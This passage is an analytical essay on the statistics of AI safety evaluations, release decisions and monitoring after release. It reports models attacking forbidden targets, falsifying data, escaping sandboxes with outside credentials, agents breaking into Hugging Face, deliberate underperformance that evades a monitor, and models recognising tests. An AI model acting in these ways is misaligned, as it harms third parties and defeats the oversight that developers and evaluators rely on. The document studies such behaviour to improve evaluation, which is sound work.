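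Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, CB-2, concerns help with developing novel weapons. The company judged that Opus 5.5 fell below this threshold, partly because it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. Anthropic had made the earlier judgement "with some uncertainty" (*System Card* for Mythos 5.1, 2026), and that uncertainty also applies to the judgement about Opus 5.5.

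*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, calls comparing a new model with earlier ones a relative capability assessment. The new model counts as acceptable if it is less capable than one already considered safe, or about as capable as one with adequate safeguards that it will share. The method requires little testing, but small increases can add up. If each version may be 10% more capable than the last and still count as similar, the fifth successor could be 61% more capable than the model that was thoroughly tested. Developers can prevent this by comparing every version with that original model.

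A threshold also has to be specific enough to tell whether a result crosses it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that its November 2026 model does not reach CB-2, but asks what higher score would have. He disputes a separate finding about how much the model speeds up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model, so it does not settle the dispute. But if the threshold is a doubling, as in Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5.5, a range that extends to 3 cannot show that the true factor is below 2.

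Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states likelihoods in words. It rates severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence that each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is justified only if they can fail separately, and a model that recognises when it is being tested might undermine several at once.

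*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, explains why it is hard to establish that a model has reached a threshold. Thresholds may be abstract, and evaluators cannot test the real harm. For example, they can't let an amateur build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they ask multiple-choice questions about making pathogens. They also can't run the tests constantly, and a model may change between them.

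A score just below a threshold is poor evidence of safety. The UK government's AI Security Institute advises having less confidence in the argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability as its results approach the threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls for developers to demonstrate a large margin below the threshold, because better tools may make a model more capable after its release.

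### What the samples allow

If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.26)^10 is about 0.05. The same calculation puts limits on several results for Astra. The bounds apply to similar tasks under the same test conditions:

| Result | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Solved 0 of 7 hardest hacking challenges | 35% |
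| Attacked forbidden targets in 2 of 500 runs | 1.25% |
| Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs | 0.25% |
| Received 0 flags of the highest severity in 54,218 tasks | 0.006% |

The first result comes from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts watched the model compromise a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a build that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official version. An evaluator who limited each attempt to one day would have recorded a failed attack.

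UK AISI ran the 500 simulated hacking exercises in the second row. The instructions excluded the internet, and Astra attacked outside targets in two runs. In another 499 runs, the instructions did not mention internet access, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of them (12%). A certificate based on the 500 runs would therefore not cover users whose instructions don't mention internet access.

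Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did the 10,000 runs. It considers its low rates weak evidence either way, because it had only three days and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. The 54,218 tasks come from a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, and the bound based on them covers only misbehaviour that the automatic monitor would flag.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The sample is large enough to put the underlying rate in this test below about 4%. Anthropic rated the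 risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, but found that Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than Anthropic's other recent models that it was being tested.

Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised it to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability. In testing, Astra never attacked a decoy system planted near its assigned target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half of its runs. This is strong evidence that Astra improves on Sol, but OpenAI warns that the test covers only two decoy services in unusually hard hacking tasks.

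Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several published negative findings rest on too few trials. To reach sound ones, they propose the SPRT, which they report needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They do not name the underpowered evaluations or state the error limits behind the 40% in their published abstract, but the figure is plausible. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, with both errors limited to 5%. A fixed test needs 628 trials, while the SPRT averages about 390 at the lower rate, or 38% fewer. If she is willing to fail a model for a single success, a fixed test of 299 trials is enough, and the SPRT does not reduce that number.

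An evaluator who tests several capabilities at once may need a statistical correction, such as Bonferroni's. With ten capabilities and a threshold of 1%, Bonferroni's correction raises the number of clean trials needed for each capability from 299 to 528. The evaluator needs no correction if release requires the model to pass all ten tests, because a model that is dangerous in even one respect still has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability.

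### A release test, step by step

An evaluator could combine the methods described so far into a procedure like this one, and publish it before testing begins:

1. Define the harm and the trial. Each trial is one request, drawn at random from a stated source, together with the model's reply. No two requests share a template, and a person checks the grading.
2. Set the tolerated rate, here 1%. Someone other than the developer should choose it.
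3. Limit false certification and false alarms to 5% each.
4. Run the paired tests, one against "unsafe" and one against "safe", with bets on harm rates of 0.5% and 2%.
5. Set a maximum of 1,000 trials.
6. Treat any change to the model as a new model. Its count starts from zero, and each resubmission gets half the previous error limit, so that all versions together have at most a 10% chance of false certification.
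7. State what happens if the model reaches the maximum without a verdict.

Suppose the model gives only one harmful reply, on trial 212. The evaluator certifies it at trial 734 instead of 595. With three harmful replies, she could not have certified it before trial 1,011, which is past the maximum number of trials, so she could have stopped testing at the third. The model would then have been neither certified nor shown to be unsafe.

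The developer might prefer to fix the fault after trial 212. But the repaired model would need 733 clean trials under its stricter limit, while the existing one needs only 522 more. The procedure therefore gives the developer a reason to leave a fault alone, which is acceptable only if the policy can tolerate the harm at a rate of 1%. The schedule also discourages endless resubmission, because a fourth version could not pass within 1,000 trials even with a clean record.

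The last step matters more than it may seem, because many evaluations will end without a verdict:

| True harm rate | Released if "no verdict" means withhold | Released if "no verdict" means release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 21% | over 99% |
| 1% | 1% | at least 95% |
| 2% | under 0.1% | up to 38% |

The same 1,000 trials can thus block most models that meet the policy or pass most that narrowly fail it. A fixed test of the same length that allowed up to four harmful replies would certify 44% of models with a harm rate of 0.5%, but it would reach a verdict only at or near the end.

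### Withhold or release?

The first argument for withholding a model after an inconclusive test is that releasing it would reward the developer for testing as little as possible. In the procedure above, no model can fail in fewer than five trials, so under that policy a developer could guarantee release by capping the test at four. If inconclusive models are withheld, the developer has to produce enough evidence for release, and it is usually the party best able to do so. The public would bear much of the harm but cannot run the tests.

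Withholding a model also has drawbacks. If the tolerated failure rate is 1%, a developer can get most safe models approved by running more trials. If it is one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure, and a rule that requires them may in effect ban safe models as well as unsafe ones. Delay can also do harm. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity and has begun to fix. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that policy should get such models to defenders before attackers have them.

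Whether it is better to release or withhold a model by default depends on the consequences of a mistake, as in the stopping rules based on losses. Developers can release a chatbot that may be too rude and fix it later, but they should withhold a model that may help someone start an epidemic until they have shown that it is safe enough, even if this delays some harmless models.

Developers often take a third option and release a model with restrictions. OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first, and GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers. Developers can also loosen restrictions quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users with the protections built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

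A restricted release replaces the claim "this model is not dangerous" with "these safeguards are good enough", which needs its own evidence. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not state what rate it would tolerate. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the remaining 8.5%, and the share that gets past all of them depends on whether they fail on the same requests. The standard may also change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

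Bukkapatnam and Karuturi note that regulatory frameworks, including the EU AI Act, increasingly require developers to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities before release. Such a requirement does not by itself establish how many trials are enough or which hypothesis the developer has to reject. The FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes drugs established both by specifying a margin and the confidence interval that had to fall below it.

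According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that government agencies or licensed organisations test new models, and that regulators be able to block a release if the risk is unacceptable. Such a law would still need a default for inconclusive test results. A model with such results would be released if the regulator had to prove that the risk was unacceptable, but not if the developer had to prove that it was acceptable.

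### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can find harms that are too rare for any affordable test. Suppose a model causes harm once in a million uses. A test of 3,000 prompts has a 99.7% chance of missing it, but a service with 10 million uses a day would produce about ten cases on the first day. Monitoring also covers real requests instead of the evaluator's guesses about them, and it can reveal when an update has made the model worse. The reject-only tests that health authorities use for vaccines suit this purpose.

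OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes monitoring as one of several layers of protection, along with alignment tests and isolated environments. The company has tried its newer monitoring system on a recorded incident from July, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. In September it flagged a live escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

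These results are encouraging, but two detections in two known incidents are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22%, even if the incidents were a random sample. The sample was not random, because it leaves out any escape that the system missed and nobody discovered. When OpenAI asked Astra to underperform on programming tasks without getting caught, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor detected only 2.1% of the cases. A month without alerts is therefore another negative result, and its value as evidence depends on what the monitor would have caught.

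Monitoring can prevent a serious harm if the model does something detectable early enough that somebody can stop it. The Hugging Face attack left more than a day for this. A reply with a working recipe for a pathogen leaves no time unless a filter blocks it before the user sees it. If the model in the example gives out such recipes, monitoring may expose the fault on the first day, but by then about ten people will have a recipe that the developer cannot take back by switching off the model.
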